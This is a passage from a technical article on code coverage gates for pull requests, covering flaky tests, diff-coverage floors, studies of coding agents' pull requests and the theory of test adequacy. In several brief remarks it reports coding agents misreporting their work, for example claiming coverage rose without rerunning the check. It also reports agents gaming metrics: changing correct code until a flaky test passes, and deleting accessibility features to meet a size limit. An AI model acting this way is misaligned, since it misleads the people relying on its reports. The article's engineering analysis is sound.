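The same code can have different coverage from one run to the next. A test might take one path in the morning and another in the afternoon, or reach an error handler only when a network request is slow. This can happen even when every test passes, as Qlty warns its users, because a different path doesn't necessarily produce a different result.

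In 2017 the developers of CPython, the standard version of Python, were getting Codecov warnings that made no sense. In one example from Victor (2017), a change to a documentation file appeared to lower the coverage of `heapq.py`, a code file it didn't touch, by 0.77%. Victor asked whether the project could hide or disable the notifications until someone fixed the problem. Earlier in the discussion, a participant had blamed randomness in CPython's tests and suggested removing that randomness.

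Flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, are one source of this noise. In the experiments of *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023), 80.3% of flaky tests ran some statements on only some runs. The effect on overall coverage depends on how much code only those tests reach.

*Quantifying, Characterizing, and Mitigating Flakily Covered Program Elements* (Vysali, McIntosh and Adams, 2020) reports the share of statements that only flaky tests ran in three parts of OpenStack, a large open-source cloud system. A test counted as flaky if the project's records showed that it had given different results when developers reran it on the same change. The share was 10.1% of all statements in Neutron, 5.1% in Nova and 0.14% in Cinder. If every flaky test in Neutron stopped reaching its code, coverage there would fall from 87.4%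 to 77.3%.

Yet Vysali and colleagues measured coverage ten times for each project and got identical results every time. The tests had been flaky in OpenStack's automated pipeline, but none failed in the researchers' repeated runs. A project can therefore have many flaky tests and still have steady coverage figures, at least on a machine running little else. A team can measure how much its own coverage varies by running the suite repeatedly on one version of the code, in the pipeline where the gate will run.

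A limit of zero is unworkable when coverage measurements are noisy. If coverage varies at random around a steady average, about half of the pull requests that change nothing will come out below the baseline. A ratchet makes this worse because it saves the highest coverage so far as the baseline, so an ordinary run looks like a loss. Bernstein's tolerance of 0.05 points is meant to absorb tiny differences in decimal arithmetic. In a codebase of 10,000 lines it amounts to five lines, and a single flaky test could easily change the coverage of more than that.

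A tolerance for noise also lets through untested code, because the gate doesn't distinguish noise from untested code as the cause of a fall. The Codecov settings of one Apache project use the automatic target with a tolerance of 1%. According to a comment in the file, this allows for repeated runs, flaky tests and changes to the list of ignored files. In a codebase of a million lines with 85% coverage, it would also let a single change add up to 11,904 untested lines. The project's check on changed lines is informational, so it wouldn't block them either.

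For teams with flaky tests, Codecov suggests a much looser tolerance of 10%, though it tells them to adjust the number to how flaky their tests are. In the codebase of 10,000 lines, one pull request could then add the same 1,333 untested lines that took twenty merges under the 0.5-point limit. A team that needed ten points would do better to repair its tests first, because a limit that loose would catch little besides a broken test run.

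Missing data can look like noise, but a wider tolerance is the wrong fix because a missing report could account for any amount of code. Large projects often split their tests into groups that each upload a report, and total coverage drops if one upload fails. Codecov's *Unexpected Coverage Changes* recommends first checking that both versions have the same number of successful reports. If no report arrives at all, Codecov's status passes by default, and Bernstein's script skips the comparison with a warning. This is reasonable for a documentation change, which may not run the tests, but it also means that a failed upload can leave a code change unchecked against the limit.

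### Why a team needs both limits

A coverage floor on changed lines deals with untested additions much better than a regression limit does, and it applies the same standard in a codebase of any size. It also gives some protection to overall coverage. After an addition, overall coverage is a weighted average of C, the coverage of the old lines, and the coverage of the new ones, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Overall coverage therefore can't fall below the lower of C and the floor f, as long as every addition meets the floor, nobody deletes any code and no old line loses coverage. Under these conditions, the drift from 85% towards an 80% floor, described earlier, stops at 80%, and a codebase that starts at 43% can't go below 43%.

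Ordinary editing breaks one of these conditions, because modifying a line counts as deleting it and adding another. If a team gradually rewrites all 8,500 covered lines in the example codebase, and tests cover exactly 80% of the new lines in each pull request, every pull request meets the floor. But only 6,800 of the 10,000 lines end up covered, or 68%. A real team is unlikely to rewrite only its tested code, but a floor on changed lines doesn't guarantee the same floor on total coverage.

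Old lines can also lose coverage without being edited, as when someone deletes a test. Qlty's *Troubleshooting Code Coverage Issues* describes another cause, in which tests of one file reach a second file through a function call. If someone removes the call, the second file loses coverage although nobody touched it. An update to a third-party package can similarly change the path that the tests take. A regression limit counts these lines, which is its main value for a team that already has a floor.

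The table applies a floor of 80% and a limit of 0.5 points to four changes, all starting from 10,000 lines at 85%. It assumes a tool that doesn't adjust the baseline for deletions.

| Change | Diff coverage | Overall coverage afterwards | Floor | Regression limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 50 untested lines | 0% | 84.6% | Blocks | Passes |
| Adds 40 tested lines and deletes the only test of 300 old lines | 100% | 82.1% | Passes | Blocks |
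| Deletes 1,000 covered lines | No lines to count | 83.3% | Passes | Blocks (false alarm) |
| Adds 300 tested lines while 40 old lines lose coverage | 100% | 85.05% | Passes | Passes |

The deleted test in the second row is a serious loss, but it is caught only because the codebase is small. In a codebase of a million lines, the same change would lower overall coverage by 0.03 points and pass. In the last row, the new tested lines more than make up for the old lines that lost coverage, so overall coverage rises and the change passes both limits.

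To find such losses, a tool has to compare the old lines one by one. Hilton, Bell and Marinov (2018), in *A Large-Scale Study of Test Coverage Evolution*, proposed measures that separate the coverage of a change from the coverage of everything else, and changes in the percentage from changes in which statements the tests run. A total can stay at 85% while the tests stop running one part of the program and start running another. The steady total would mislead a team that cares about a particular part, such as the code that handles payments.

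GitHub gives reviewers some of this information in a pull request comment that lists the ten files whose coverage changed most, as described in *Viewing code coverage on pull requests*. The list can include files that the author didn't edit. The reviewer still makes the decision, and in a large change an important file may be missing from the list.

GitHub's merge rule still does not set a minimum for diff coverage. A team that relies on the rule alone therefore has the weaker of the two defenses against untested new code, and that defense gets weaker as the codebase grows. The team can add a minimum by running a tool such as diff-cover in its pipeline and making the result a required check.

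## Choosing the numbers for changes written by coding agents

Knowing how well tested agents' pull requests currently are helps a team choose a minimum percentage for diff coverage, because it shows how many of them a given minimum would block.

### What agents submit

In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral, Lam and Moran measured diff coverage for 1,877 merged pull requests from the sample described earlier. For each one, they ran the repository's whole test suite on the finished code. If the agent had changed any tests, they then undid only those changes and ran the suite again. The code under test was the same in both runs, so any difference in diff coverage came from the agent's test changes.

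| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| Changed lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Median pull request, existing tests only | 71.1% | 0% |
| Pull requests with test changes | 64 | 605 |
| Their average diff coverage without the agent's test changes | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Their average diff coverage with those changes | 86.1% | 34.5% |
| Pull requests in which the agent's tests raised diff coverage | 23 (35.9%) | 136 (22.5%) |

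The averages improved, but most pull requests with test changes gained nothing. If coverage did not change in the others, those that improved gained about 43 percentage points on average in both languages. Pull requests that added features gained the most. In the 17 Java ones that also changed tests, average diff coverage rose from 39.7% to 87.0%.

In many of the Java pull requests without a coverage gain, existing tests already ran every changed line, so no gain was possible. This was rare in Python, where about three quarters of the pull requests without a gain contained new tests that ran other code and missed the lines the agent had changed. A rule that every pull request must include tests would have let these through, whereas a minimum for diff coverage would have exposed them.

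Based on the same figures, an 80% floor would have stopped at least 57% of the Python pull requests and 39% of the Java ones. In Python, existing tests ran none of the changed lines in 1,079 pull requests, and agents' tests raised coverage in only 136. Even if all 136 were among the 1,079, the other 943 stayed at 0%. In Java, at least 107 of the 213 pull requests had 71.1% coverage or less from existing tests. Agents' tests could have raised coverage in at most 23 of those, so at least 84 stayed below 80%.

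A coverage floor wouldn't have permanently blocked all of these changes. An agent that learns which lines lack tests can add tests and resubmit, and a gate that exempts small changes would have passed some of them. Some of the zeros could come from tests that didn't run properly on the researchers' machines. Dipongkor and colleagues don't establish why so many of the Python tests missed the changed lines.

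Error handling was tested least. Tests missed 86.0% of the added lines in Java's try-catch blocks, which handle runtime errors, and 81.0% of those in Python's equivalent. The Java figure is based on only 43 lines, but tests also missed 67.5% of the Java statements that raise an error, compared with 16.1% of ordinary assignments. An 80% floor may do little to fix this. If 10 of the 50 lines in a change handle errors, the change can reach 80% without a test for any of them. Raising the floor to 85% would require tests for only three of the ten, so having a reviewer check which lines are uncovered is probably more useful.

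The sample is limited to merged pull requests from repositories that had at least ten by agents and that the researchers could build (10 of 14 in Java and 34 of 55 in Python). The Java repositories were much smaller than those in the full dataset, with a median of 29,000 lines against 102,000. One agent, Codex, made most of the pull requests in the starting data. That data dates from 2025, and newer agents may well test their changes better.

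### Agents compared with people

Dipongkor and colleagues studied no human pull requests, so their results can't show whether the low figures are specific to agents. Milanese and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests in Java. For the coverage part of their study, they built and tested 95 of their 391 repositories, which gave them 3,619 pull requests that changed tests. Agents had left traces in 1,552 of these.

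In a typical repository, tests ran 51.3% of the new lines of production code (code other than tests) when an agent took part, and 48.1% when there was no sign of one. The 95% confidence interval for this 3.2-point difference runs from 2.6 points in favor of people to 8.9 points in favor of agents, so the study detects no difference but doesn't establish that the two groups are equal. In both groups, tests added or modified in the same pull request ran about three quarters of the covered new lines.

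One difference was statistically significant. In pull requests that changed only tests, the tests covered 44.5% of the classes (units of Java code) they ran when an agent took part and 55.6% when no agent did. Only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups, so the result needs confirming in a larger sample.

At first sight the two studies disagree about Java. Both looked at agent pull requests with test changes, but Dipongkor and colleagues report an average of 86.1% and the estimate by Milanese and colleagues is 51.3%. Several differences in the samples and methods could contribute:

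- The figure of 86.1% comes from 64 pull requests in at most 10 repositories, while the other study has 95 repositories and far more pull requests.
- Dipongkor and colleagues give each pull request equal weight. Milanese and colleagues give more weight to those with more lines, and large changes are less well covered. In their model, coverage of new lines in human pull requests falls from about 61% for a 10-line change to 42% for a 1,000-line change.
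- The agent pull requests in the later study are those with any trace of an agent, so people may have written much of the code.

Python may also differ. Milanese and colleagues cite a study by Alves and Teixeira in which pull requests made by AI alone had higher diff coverage than human ones, though that study pooled data across its repositories.

These results give little support to the argument that agents need a stricter floor because they test less than people do. In Java, at least, an 80% floor would be hard for both to meet. How agents compared with people also varied so much between repositories that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. A team would learn more from the diff coverage of its own last hundred agent pull requests.

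### Published levels

Several organizations publish coverage levels, most of them set with human authors in mind. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020) describe Google's guidance. bestpractices.dev's *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (All Levels)* sets the conditions for the Open Source Security Foundation's badge, which open-source projects can earn at several levels. In *PSA*, Rice (2024) announced a stricter minimum for Chromium's network code.

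| Source | What it applies to | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Arguelles and colleagues | Whole product | 60% "acceptable", 75% "commendable", 90% "exemplary" |
| Arguelles and colleagues | Each change | 90% as a lower threshold, 99% as a reasonable goal |
| bestpractices.dev, silver badge | Whole project | 80% of statements |
| bestpractices.dev, gold badge | Whole project | 90% of statements and 80% of branches |
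| Chromium, default for teams using the check | Changed lines | 70% |
| Rice | Changed lines in network code | 90% |
| Sonar, gate for agents | New code | 80% (lines and conditions combined) |

Google's guidance recommends higher coverage for each change than for the whole product. This is sensible for most teams, because new code is easier to test than old code. The levels for whole products are only advice. According to The Coder Cafe, a newsletter whose author works at Google, the company has no hard requirement for coverage, and many teams use a tool that warns about a significant drop without blocking the change.

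Arguelles and colleagues say that no coverage percentage suits every product. They would set the level by how much a failure could harm the business, how often people will change the code, how long the code will last and how complex it is. Rice's 90% follows this reasoning. Android apps use Chromium's network code through a library called Cronet, in configurations that Chrome doesn't use. A code path that Chrome's users never exercise may therefore be critical to one of those apps. Chromium raised the coverage floor after an incident with Cronet.

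None of these sources bases its percentage on fault data, and Arguelles and colleagues call it an open question whether coverage alone reduces defects. The round numbers are judgments about how much testing is worth the effort, and agents have changed how much effort testing takes.

### What happens when tests are cheap

Sonar argues that teams can be stricter with agents than with people, because having to reach 90% coverage slows a person down but is "just another prompt" for an agent. However, Sonar's own gate for agents stays at 80%.

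Singh, Mehta and Ho's *How Cursor AI Cut Legacy Code Coverage Time by 85%* gives an example of the falling effort needed to raise coverage at Salesforce, which makes business software. One team had to meet a company-wide mandate of 80% coverage for old code inherited from an acquisition, with less than 10% coverage in some repositories. Most other teams had done the work by hand in early 2025, taking an average of 26 engineer-days per module. With the AI coding tool Cursor, this team needed four days, and it reached 80% in 76 repositories.

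At first Cursor modified hundreds of files at once, and the engineers had to undo everything. They then worked on one class at a time, stepped in when the tool got stuck in a loop of failed repairs, and used SonarQube as the final check on coverage. Writing the tests also revealed a fault in a health check. It was supposed to raise an alarm if either of two databases was down, but it did so only when both were.

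This is a company's account of its own success, and the 26-day baseline comes from other teams' code, which may have been harder or easier to test. A large time saving is plausible, but its exact size is uncertain. Much of the output was also very simple. For classes that mainly hold data, the team had Cursor copy a template across hundreds of similar files, producing 180,000 lines in 12 days. Singh and colleagues say engineers reviewed all the generated code, but at 15,000 lines a day, the review of those files was probably light.

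When 80% coverage took weeks of manual work, reaching it was some evidence that engineers had studied the code. It is weaker evidence when it takes four days. Tests that take less effort to write make a higher minimum practical, but they also make it easier to reach any minimum without much thought.

### The argument over 100%

Logic's *AI Is Forcing Us To Write Good Code* describes a six-person software team that requires 100% coverage and considers this its most valuable rule for agents. At 95%, someone still has to decide which code is important enough to test. It's also hard to spot a new uncovered line among the 5,000 that a 100,000-line codebase would already have. At 100%, any uncovered line must come from the current change, so the coverage report becomes a list of tests to write and the agent has fewer decisions to make.

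Logic sees the 100% coverage rule as a way to make the agent demonstrate what each line does with an executable example, not as a guarantee that the code has no bugs. But the rule doesn't quite require such a demonstration, since a line counts as covered once a test runs it, whatever the test checks.

A floor of 100% on changed lines would provide much of what Logic wants, even in a poorly tested old codebase. Applying the rule to the whole codebase also protects old lines. If a change stops the tests from reaching one of them, the total falls below 100% and the gate blocks the change, however large the codebase is. A regression limit in percentage points protects old lines less well. This is a good reason to adopt the whole-codebase rule early in a young codebase. In the old library at 43%, the rule would require years of catching up, or at least a project like the one at Salesforce.

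Logic says the level is easy to maintain once a team has reached it, but gives no figures on faults or time spent. Arguelles and colleagues warn that chasing the last few points produces a false sense of security and low-value tests that someone has to maintain. The Coder Cafe adds that such tests can be tied so closely to the code that they become hard to maintain. An agent can write these tests quickly, but people still have to review them and the suite has to run them at every change.

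Forestwalk's *Test Coverage Won't Save You* raises a different objection, that tests are necessary but mostly check whether code still does what it did before. It was a response to Garry Tan, head of the startup investor Y Combinator, who had called for 90% coverage on every pull request as the main way to keep agents on track. Pike (2026), in *Link*, identifies the author as Jenn Cooper, Forestwalk's chief technology officer.

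A high coverage floor can entrench a poor design. An agent copies patterns it finds in the repository, so if there are already three slightly different ways to fetch data, it may extend any of them or add a fourth. Each version can be correct and well tested, and so meet the floor. The tests then make the duplicates harder to remove, because anyone who merges them has to rewrite the tests as well.

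*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) provides evidence for the first part of this. It compared code from agents' and humans' pull requests and found an average redundancy score of 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people. It didn't test whether coverage floors make the duplication worse, and Forestwalk offers only its own experience, without measurements. The effect must also depend on the tests, since those that check a feature's final result can survive a complete rewrite of the code behind it, unlike those tied to each internal function.

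Forestwalk addresses this by adding other checks. One blocks a type of call that could freeze a live meeting, and another limits how much a pull request can increase the size of the code sent to the user's browser. Before a pull request opens, an AI check looks for new code that competes with an existing pattern. Another runs every night and looks for tests that protect designs the company has abandoned. A team could use all of these with any coverage floor, so the objection is a reason not to rely on coverage alone, but only a weak reason to choose 70% over 90%.

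For most teams, covering 80% of changed lines seems a reasonable starting minimum, with 90% or more for code where a failure would be serious. The traditional argument for a lower figure, that tests take the author time to write, is weaker when an agent writes them. Review time, slower test runs and brittle tests are still reasons not to require 100%, though they matter less in a small, new codebase than in a large, old one.

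### Trial runs, exclusions and missing reports

A team can see what a floor would do before enforcing it. GitHub recommends starting a new rule in the trial mode mentioned earlier and making it binding only once the results match the team's standard. More pull requests will probably fail the trial than the rule eventually blocks, because contributors have no reason to add tests during the trial. It helps to read a sample of the failures as well as count them. Some will be untested code, but others may be renamed variables or reports that failed to match the files, and lowering the floor is the wrong remedy for those.

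A team can leave the rule in trial mode or show the percentage as a warning, as many teams at Google do, but a warning works only if someone reads it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub receive no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do take place. Where that is true of a team, a warning on an agent's pull request may go unread, so the case for blocking is stronger than for human changes.

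Exclusions matter as much as the percentage. If a codebase has 10,000 lines at 85% coverage and the team excludes the 1,500 uncovered lines from the calculation, coverage rises to 100% without any new tests. Two teams with the same floor can therefore have very different standards. Chromium keeps exclusions narrow. Its check leaves out test files, and developers have no long-term exclusion list to which they can add other files. In addition to the reasons for an exception mentioned earlier, a developer can say that the tests exist but are disabled, that they will follow in a separate change, or that the tool has reported too little coverage. The last reason gives the team a record of how often the measurement is wrong.

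Agents now often set up coverage measurement too. GitHub's *Code coverage automatic enablement in Code Quality settings* (2026) describes an option, added in August, that has an AI agent write the workflow for collecting coverage and submit it as a pull request for a person to review. The reviewer should check which tests the workflow runs and which folders it leaves out, because every later coverage percentage depends on both.

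Codecov's status passes by default when no report arrives. GitHub warns that its code-quality thresholds could instead block every pull request if the workflow behind them isn't reporting results, and it tells teams to confirm first that the workflow runs on a recent pull request. Blocking is the safer default for changes written by agents, because people will soon notice that nothing can merge but may not notice that unmeasured code is getting through. If missing reports block merging, documentation changes that don't run the tests need an exemption.

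### Feedback while the agent works

When GitHub's rule blocks a pull request, the author sees a message such as "Line coverage 22.0% is below minimum 50.0%". GitHub's *Resolving a block on your pull request* tells the author to find the poorly covered files in a summary comment, add tests and push the changes. The check then runs again. An agent can follow these steps, but each attempt requires a full pipeline run.

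It's quicker to give the agent the result before it submits anything. Klarlabs' *The agent loop, end to end* shows how to do this with coverctl, a coverage tool that agents can call during a session. In its example, an agent adds a function that validates email addresses and then calls the tool. The check fails because coverage in that part of the codebase is 78.2%, below the floor of 80%, and the tool lists the uncovered lines, which are the error paths. The agent writes tests for empty and malformed addresses and calls the tool again until the check passes. Klarlabs makes the tool, and the example is an illustration, not a measured result. However, Dipongkor and colleagues recommend the same kind of feedback, based on the Python pull requests in which new tests missed the changed lines. A diff coverage of 0% would at least show the agent that its tests had missed those lines.

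The wording of the failure message can affect what the agent does next. Forestwalk found that agents pursued the numbers in its checks too literally. When told to reduce the size of the browser code, they sometimes deleted helpful text or accessibility features. The company now puts advice in the failure message, including what the agent must not sacrifice and how to justify an intentional increase. It says agents often overlook the same advice in a general instruction file. A coverage message could likewise include the uncovered lines, an instruction to test the required behavior, and an explanation of how to request an exception for code that isn't worth testing.

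Checks during a session have to be fast because the agent may run them many times per task. Logic's suite has more than 10,000 assertions and finishes in about a minute, partly because the team caches responses from outside services. Without the cache, a run takes 20 to 30 minutes.

Stored responses make the tests faster, but they may no longer match what the service returns. Logic therefore runs the tests again without them in its pipeline, after someone has approved the pull request. A second run on a clean machine is also useful because the agent's working copy may contain files or settings that the repository lacks, and Klarlabs warns that agents sometimes claim coverage has risen without having rerun the check. The merge gate should use only the result from the clean machine.

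### Tests that give the same result every time

KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for managing groups of servers, shows what can go wrong when a project uses tests to decide which changes to merge. One developer built it with two coding agents and described the experience in an article published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project. After two weeks of fast progress, the agents began to break old features while adding new ones. In response, the developer wrote instructions for the agents, added many more tests, and raised coverage to 91%. About 81% of pull requests were accepted over 82 days.

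A test of a drag-and-drop feature nearly undid this because it passed only about 85% of the time. Because test results controlled merging, the test blocked good pull requests at random, and the developer says that weak ones got through. It took three days to find the cause, which was the timing of an animation on the pipeline's machines.

A person who knows that a test is flaky will usually rerun it, but an agent may treat the failure as real and change correct code until the test happens to pass. Small failure rates also add up. Two independent tests that each pass 85% of the time would together block 28% of good changes, and a suite of 1,000 tests that each pass 99.99% of the time would fail about one run in ten.

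Automatic retries reduce the false alarms but let more faulty changes through. If a test may run up to three times and has to pass only once, the drag-and-drop test would block just 0.3% of good changes. But a change with a real timing fault that makes a test fail half the time would pass 87.5% of the time, up from 50% with a single run.

It's better to find unreliable tests before the merge gate depends on them, by running the whole suite repeatedly on unchanged code. Twenty runs have a 96% chance of exposing a test that passes 85% of the time, but only an 18% chance of exposing one that passes 99% of the time, so the team also needs to keep a record of tests that fail and then pass on the same code. The team can remove an unreliable test from the gate while someone repairs it, and still run it every night. Any code that only this test runs will then count as uncovered in the gate, so coverage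 may fall until the repaired test returns.

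## What coverage proves about correctness

If a pull request has 100% diff coverage and all tests pass, this guarantees that each changed executable line ran in at least one test and that no test oracle detected a wrong result. If the coverage floor is only 80%, a pull request can pass with up to 20% of those lines never run, and the author can choose which ones.

Test coverage doesn't measure whether a program's outputs are correct. Zhu, Hall and May (1997) point out in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* that testers must check those outputs against the program's requirements, but that coverage doesn't depend on the results of those checks.

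### Five premises

A team that treats a coverage floor as a safety control relies on a longer argument, usually without spelling it out. Suppose the new code contains a fault. A test will fail, and the merge gate will stop the change, if all of these are true:

1. The coverage measurement is true.
2. At least one test runs the faulty line.
3. On at least one tested input, the faulty line makes the program give a wrong result.
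4. A test checks that result.
5. The expected value in that check is right.

The list includes the coverage measurement because it is the team's evidence that tests run the faulty line. If the premises hold for every fault the code might contain, a passing suite shows that the code has no faults.

A coverage threshold ensures only that tests run the required share of lines, which may not include a faulty one. A regression limit gives even less assurance that tests run a faulty line, because it applies to the codebase as a whole.

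A minimum coverage requirement may also help indirectly, since writing tests can reveal a mistake, as it did with the Salesforce health check. But meeting it doesn't show that anyone thought about what the code should do.

The refund function from the first section shows how the premises can fail. It wrongly refuses a refund on day 30 because line 3 reads `days < 30` instead of `days <= 30`.

The measurement is misleading if the report comes from an older version of the code or the team's settings exclude the file. An author who can edit those settings could also change the figure on purpose. If the measurement is accurate, the next premise holds for this fault, since any test that calls the function runs line 3.

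The other three premises depend on the tests. All four suites below have 100% line coverage and 100% branch coverage.

| Tests in the suite | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Days 10 and 40, with the right expected values | All pass | No test uses the one day on which the function is wrong |
| Days 10, 30 and 40, with no assertions | All pass | The function gives a wrong answer for day 30, but no test checks it |
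| Days 10, 30 and 40, expecting no refund on day 30 | All pass | The expected value is wrong in the same way as the code |
| Days 10, 30 and 40, with the right expected values | Day 30 fails | The test detects the fault |

A gate that requires full coverage and passing tests would accept the first three suites. If someone later corrects line 3, the day-30 test in the suite with the wrong expected value will fail, and the correction will look like the mistake. This is a particular risk when one agent writes both the code and the tests, because it may take the expected value from the code instead of the requirement.

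### Code that nobody wrote

The argument also holds only if there is a faulty line to run. Suppose the shop gives refunds only to customers with a receipt, but the function never checks for one. The code has no line about receipts for the coverage report to mark as uncovered, so coverage can be 100% even though the requirement is missing.

Faults of omission are common. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) cites earlier work that found "missing logic" to be programmers' most frequent mistake, and recommends tests based on the specification for finding it. That ranking is old and describes human programmers, so it may not hold for coding agents. Coverage doesn't detect missing logic, whoever writes the code.

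Some faults can be seen as either a wrong line or a missing one. Someone could fix the refund function by changing line 3, or by leaving line 3 alone and adding a rule for day 30. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) argue in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that, for this reason, a fault has no unique location in the code. They work instead with a "failure region", the set of inputs that a fix corrects. For the refund function, the region is day 30 under either fix. A test suite can reach full line coverage without using any input from the failure region.

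### Triggering a fault and detecting it

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, give formal definitions that separate wrong results from the checks that catch them. Let f be the faulty program, p a correct version of it, t a test, and oracle(t) the expected value in that test:

triggered(f, t) if and only if output(f, t) ≠ output(p, t)

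detected(f, t) if and only if triggered(f, t) and output(f, t) ≠ oracle(t)

A suite triggers or detects a fault if at least one of its tests does. On day 30, the faulty refund function returns `False` and a correct one returns `True`, so a day-30 test triggers the fault. The test also detects the fault if it expects `True`, but not if it expects `False`.

A test suite can never detect more faults than it triggers, and it may detect far fewer. In an experiment by Hamidi and colleagues, suites chosen for high coverage triggered roughly a third of the deliberately difficult faults but detected only 1–2%. The researchers could measure triggering because they had a correct version of each program. A team reviewing a pull request normally doesn't have one, so it can't calculate the same rate for its own tests.

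Running a faulty line is not enough to trigger a failure. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, describe earlier work by Voas that divides the process into execution, where the test runs the faulty code; infection, where the code puts the program into a wrong internal state; and propagation, where that state affects the output. In *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (2017), Li and Offutt added a fourth step, where the test reveals the failure by checking the part of the output that is wrong. They explain that a person testing by hand will presumably notice any visible failure, but an automated test may be checking something else.

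| Step | In the refund function | Premise it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| Reach (execution) | A test runs line 3 | The faulty line runs |
| Infect | On day 30 the comparison is false when it should be true, so `due` stays `False` | The result is wrong |
| Propagate | Line 5 returns the wrong value | The result is wrong |
| Reveal | An assertion compares the returned value with the right answer | A test checks the result, and the expected value is right |

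Coverage measures only the first step, reaching the fault. A day-10 test reaches it without infecting the program's state, because 10 is below 30 and both versions of line 3 give the same result. A fault can also infect the state without propagating to the output. If the larger program refuses refunds on sale items anyway, a day-30 test with a sale item gives the right answer even though `due` was wrong.

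Staats and colleagues give an example in which better checks matter more than extra tests. A program repeatedly reads a number and should output the number it read in the previous round, starting with 0. Because of a fault, it stores double the number it reads. A test with a single input runs every line, but the only output is the initial 0, which is right. The inputs can be any of 100 whole numbers, from −49 to 50:

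| Tests | What the tests check | Chance of detecting the fault |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 possible one-input tests | Output only | 0% |
| All 100 possible one-input tests | Output and stored number | 100% |
| One random two-input test | Output only | 99% |

The two-input test misses the fault only if its first number is 0, since doubling 0 changes nothing. Line coverage is 100% in every row.

Staats and colleagues also call an oracle complete if every correct result passes, and sound if every result that passes is correct. A test without assertions is complete but not sound. A team needs a sound oracle even to claim that its program works on the inputs it has tried. Staats and colleagues say oracles are rarely sound in practice, because many check only part of the output.

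### What a conclusive rule would need

Goodenough and Gerhart's *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975) gives conditions under which a passing test suite would prove a program correct. They depend on two properties of the rule for choosing tests. As Zhu and colleagues state them, the rule is reliable if the suites that satisfy it either all pass or all fail, and valid if, for every error in the program, at least one suite that satisfies the rule can reveal it.

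Suppose a rule is reliable and valid, and one suite that satisfies it passes. Since the rule is reliable, every other suite that satisfies it passes too. If the program had an error, at least one of these suites would fail, because the rule is valid. The program therefore has no error, provided the oracles are right.

Branch coverage of the refund function is valid but not reliable, because tests for days 10 and 30 exercise both outcomes of the decision and reveal the fault, while tests for days 10 and 40 also exercise both outcomes but pass. Reliability alone would be worthless, since a rule that always required exactly days 10 and 40 would be reliable but never reveal the fault.

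Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running all statements, decisions or even paths is usually not enough. Testing every possible input is both reliable and valid, and it would be practical for the refund function if the shop only accepted requests within a year. But a function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take almost 600 years. Zhu and colleagues credit Howden with the general result, from 1976, that no computable rule is both reliable and valid. Researchers then turned to practical approximations.

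*Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) separates whether a program has been tested enough from whether it is correct. Its eight axioms are conditions that any reasonable standard of "adequate" testing should satisfy. Under one of them, monotonicity, adding tests to an adequate suite can't make it inadequate.

From this she proved that an adequacy standard can't sensibly require a program to pass its tests. Suppose it did, and a program with an adequate suite gave a wrong result on some input. By monotonicity, the suite would still be adequate with that input added, but the program would now fail a test, which contradicts the requirement. So only completely correct programs could have an adequate suite. Coverage avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the tests pass. For example, adding a correct day-30 test to the tests for days 10 and 40 makes the suite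 fail, but coverage stays at 100%.

Line and branch coverage break three of Weyuker's axioms, and all three matter for merge gates:

- **Every program should have an adequate suite.** Some programs contain code that no input can reach, so no suite gives 100%. No algorithm can identify all such code, and a team at 80% may not know whether the rest needs more tests or can never run.
- **Testing a program adequately shouldn't always count as testing its parts adequately.** Weyuker's example is a sorting routine in a program that only ever gives it data already in order. If every line of the routine runs, coverage treats it as fully tested, though it has never had to sort anything.
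- **Testing the parts adequately shouldn't always count as testing the whole adequately.** If tests run every line of two consecutive parts, the combined program also has 100% line coverage, even if the parts interact in ways that no test has tried.

### Why a stricter measure may not find more faults

Branch coverage is stricter than line coverage, or "subsumes" it, because any suite that takes every decision outcome also runs every reachable line. Frankl and Weyuker (1993) proved in *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods* that subsumption doesn't guarantee that a suite meeting the stricter standard is better at finding faults.

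Requiring full branch coverage, the stricter standard, can make tests less likely to catch a bug than requiring full line coverage. Suppose line 3 of the refund function instead reads `days <= 31`, so that customers wrongly get a refund on day 31. A tester writes two tests, choosing days at random from 0 to 59. For full line coverage, one test must use a day from 0 to 31 and the other can use any day, so the chance that at least one uses day 31 is 4.7%. For full branch coverage, the second test must use day 32 or later, where the function is correct, so the chance falls to 3.1%.

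Stricter criteria can still be better at detecting faults. In *Provable improvements on branch testing* (1993), Frankl and Weyuker used a stronger relation between criteria that does guarantee better detection, if the tester picks one random test from each group of inputs that a criterion defines. Most of the alternatives they examined were better than branch coverage by this standard, but some criteria could do worse than others that take much less effort to satisfy.

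Zhu (1996), in *A formal analysis of the subsume relation between software test adequacy criteria*, proved that subsumption guarantees better detection if testers write tests without knowing the criterion and use it only to decide when to stop. The guarantee disappears when they write tests to satisfy the criterion, as a coding agent does when it receives a list of uncovered lines and adds tests until the gate passes.

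Hamlet and Taylor compared random tests with the same number of tests spread over groups of similar inputs. Line coverage roughly groups inputs by the lines they run. Grouping works perfectly if the inputs in each group either all succeed or all fail, but the inputs that run line 3 of the original refund function include both day 10 and day 30. When Hamlet and Taylor varied an earlier simulation, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as testing by groups.

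Hamlet and Taylor concluded that grouping has an advantage only when it puts more tests where failures are likely. The original fault, on day 30, is an example. Two random tests between days 0 and 59 have a 3.3% chance of including day 30, and so does a pair with one random test on each side of the decision. A single random test from days 29 to 31 has a 33% chance. Coverage doesn't show which inputs are risky, so a tester can't use it to choose those three days. Hamlet and Taylor's results come from models with assumed failure rates, and they said that only empirical studies could validate the theory.

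### Coverage is not a failure rate

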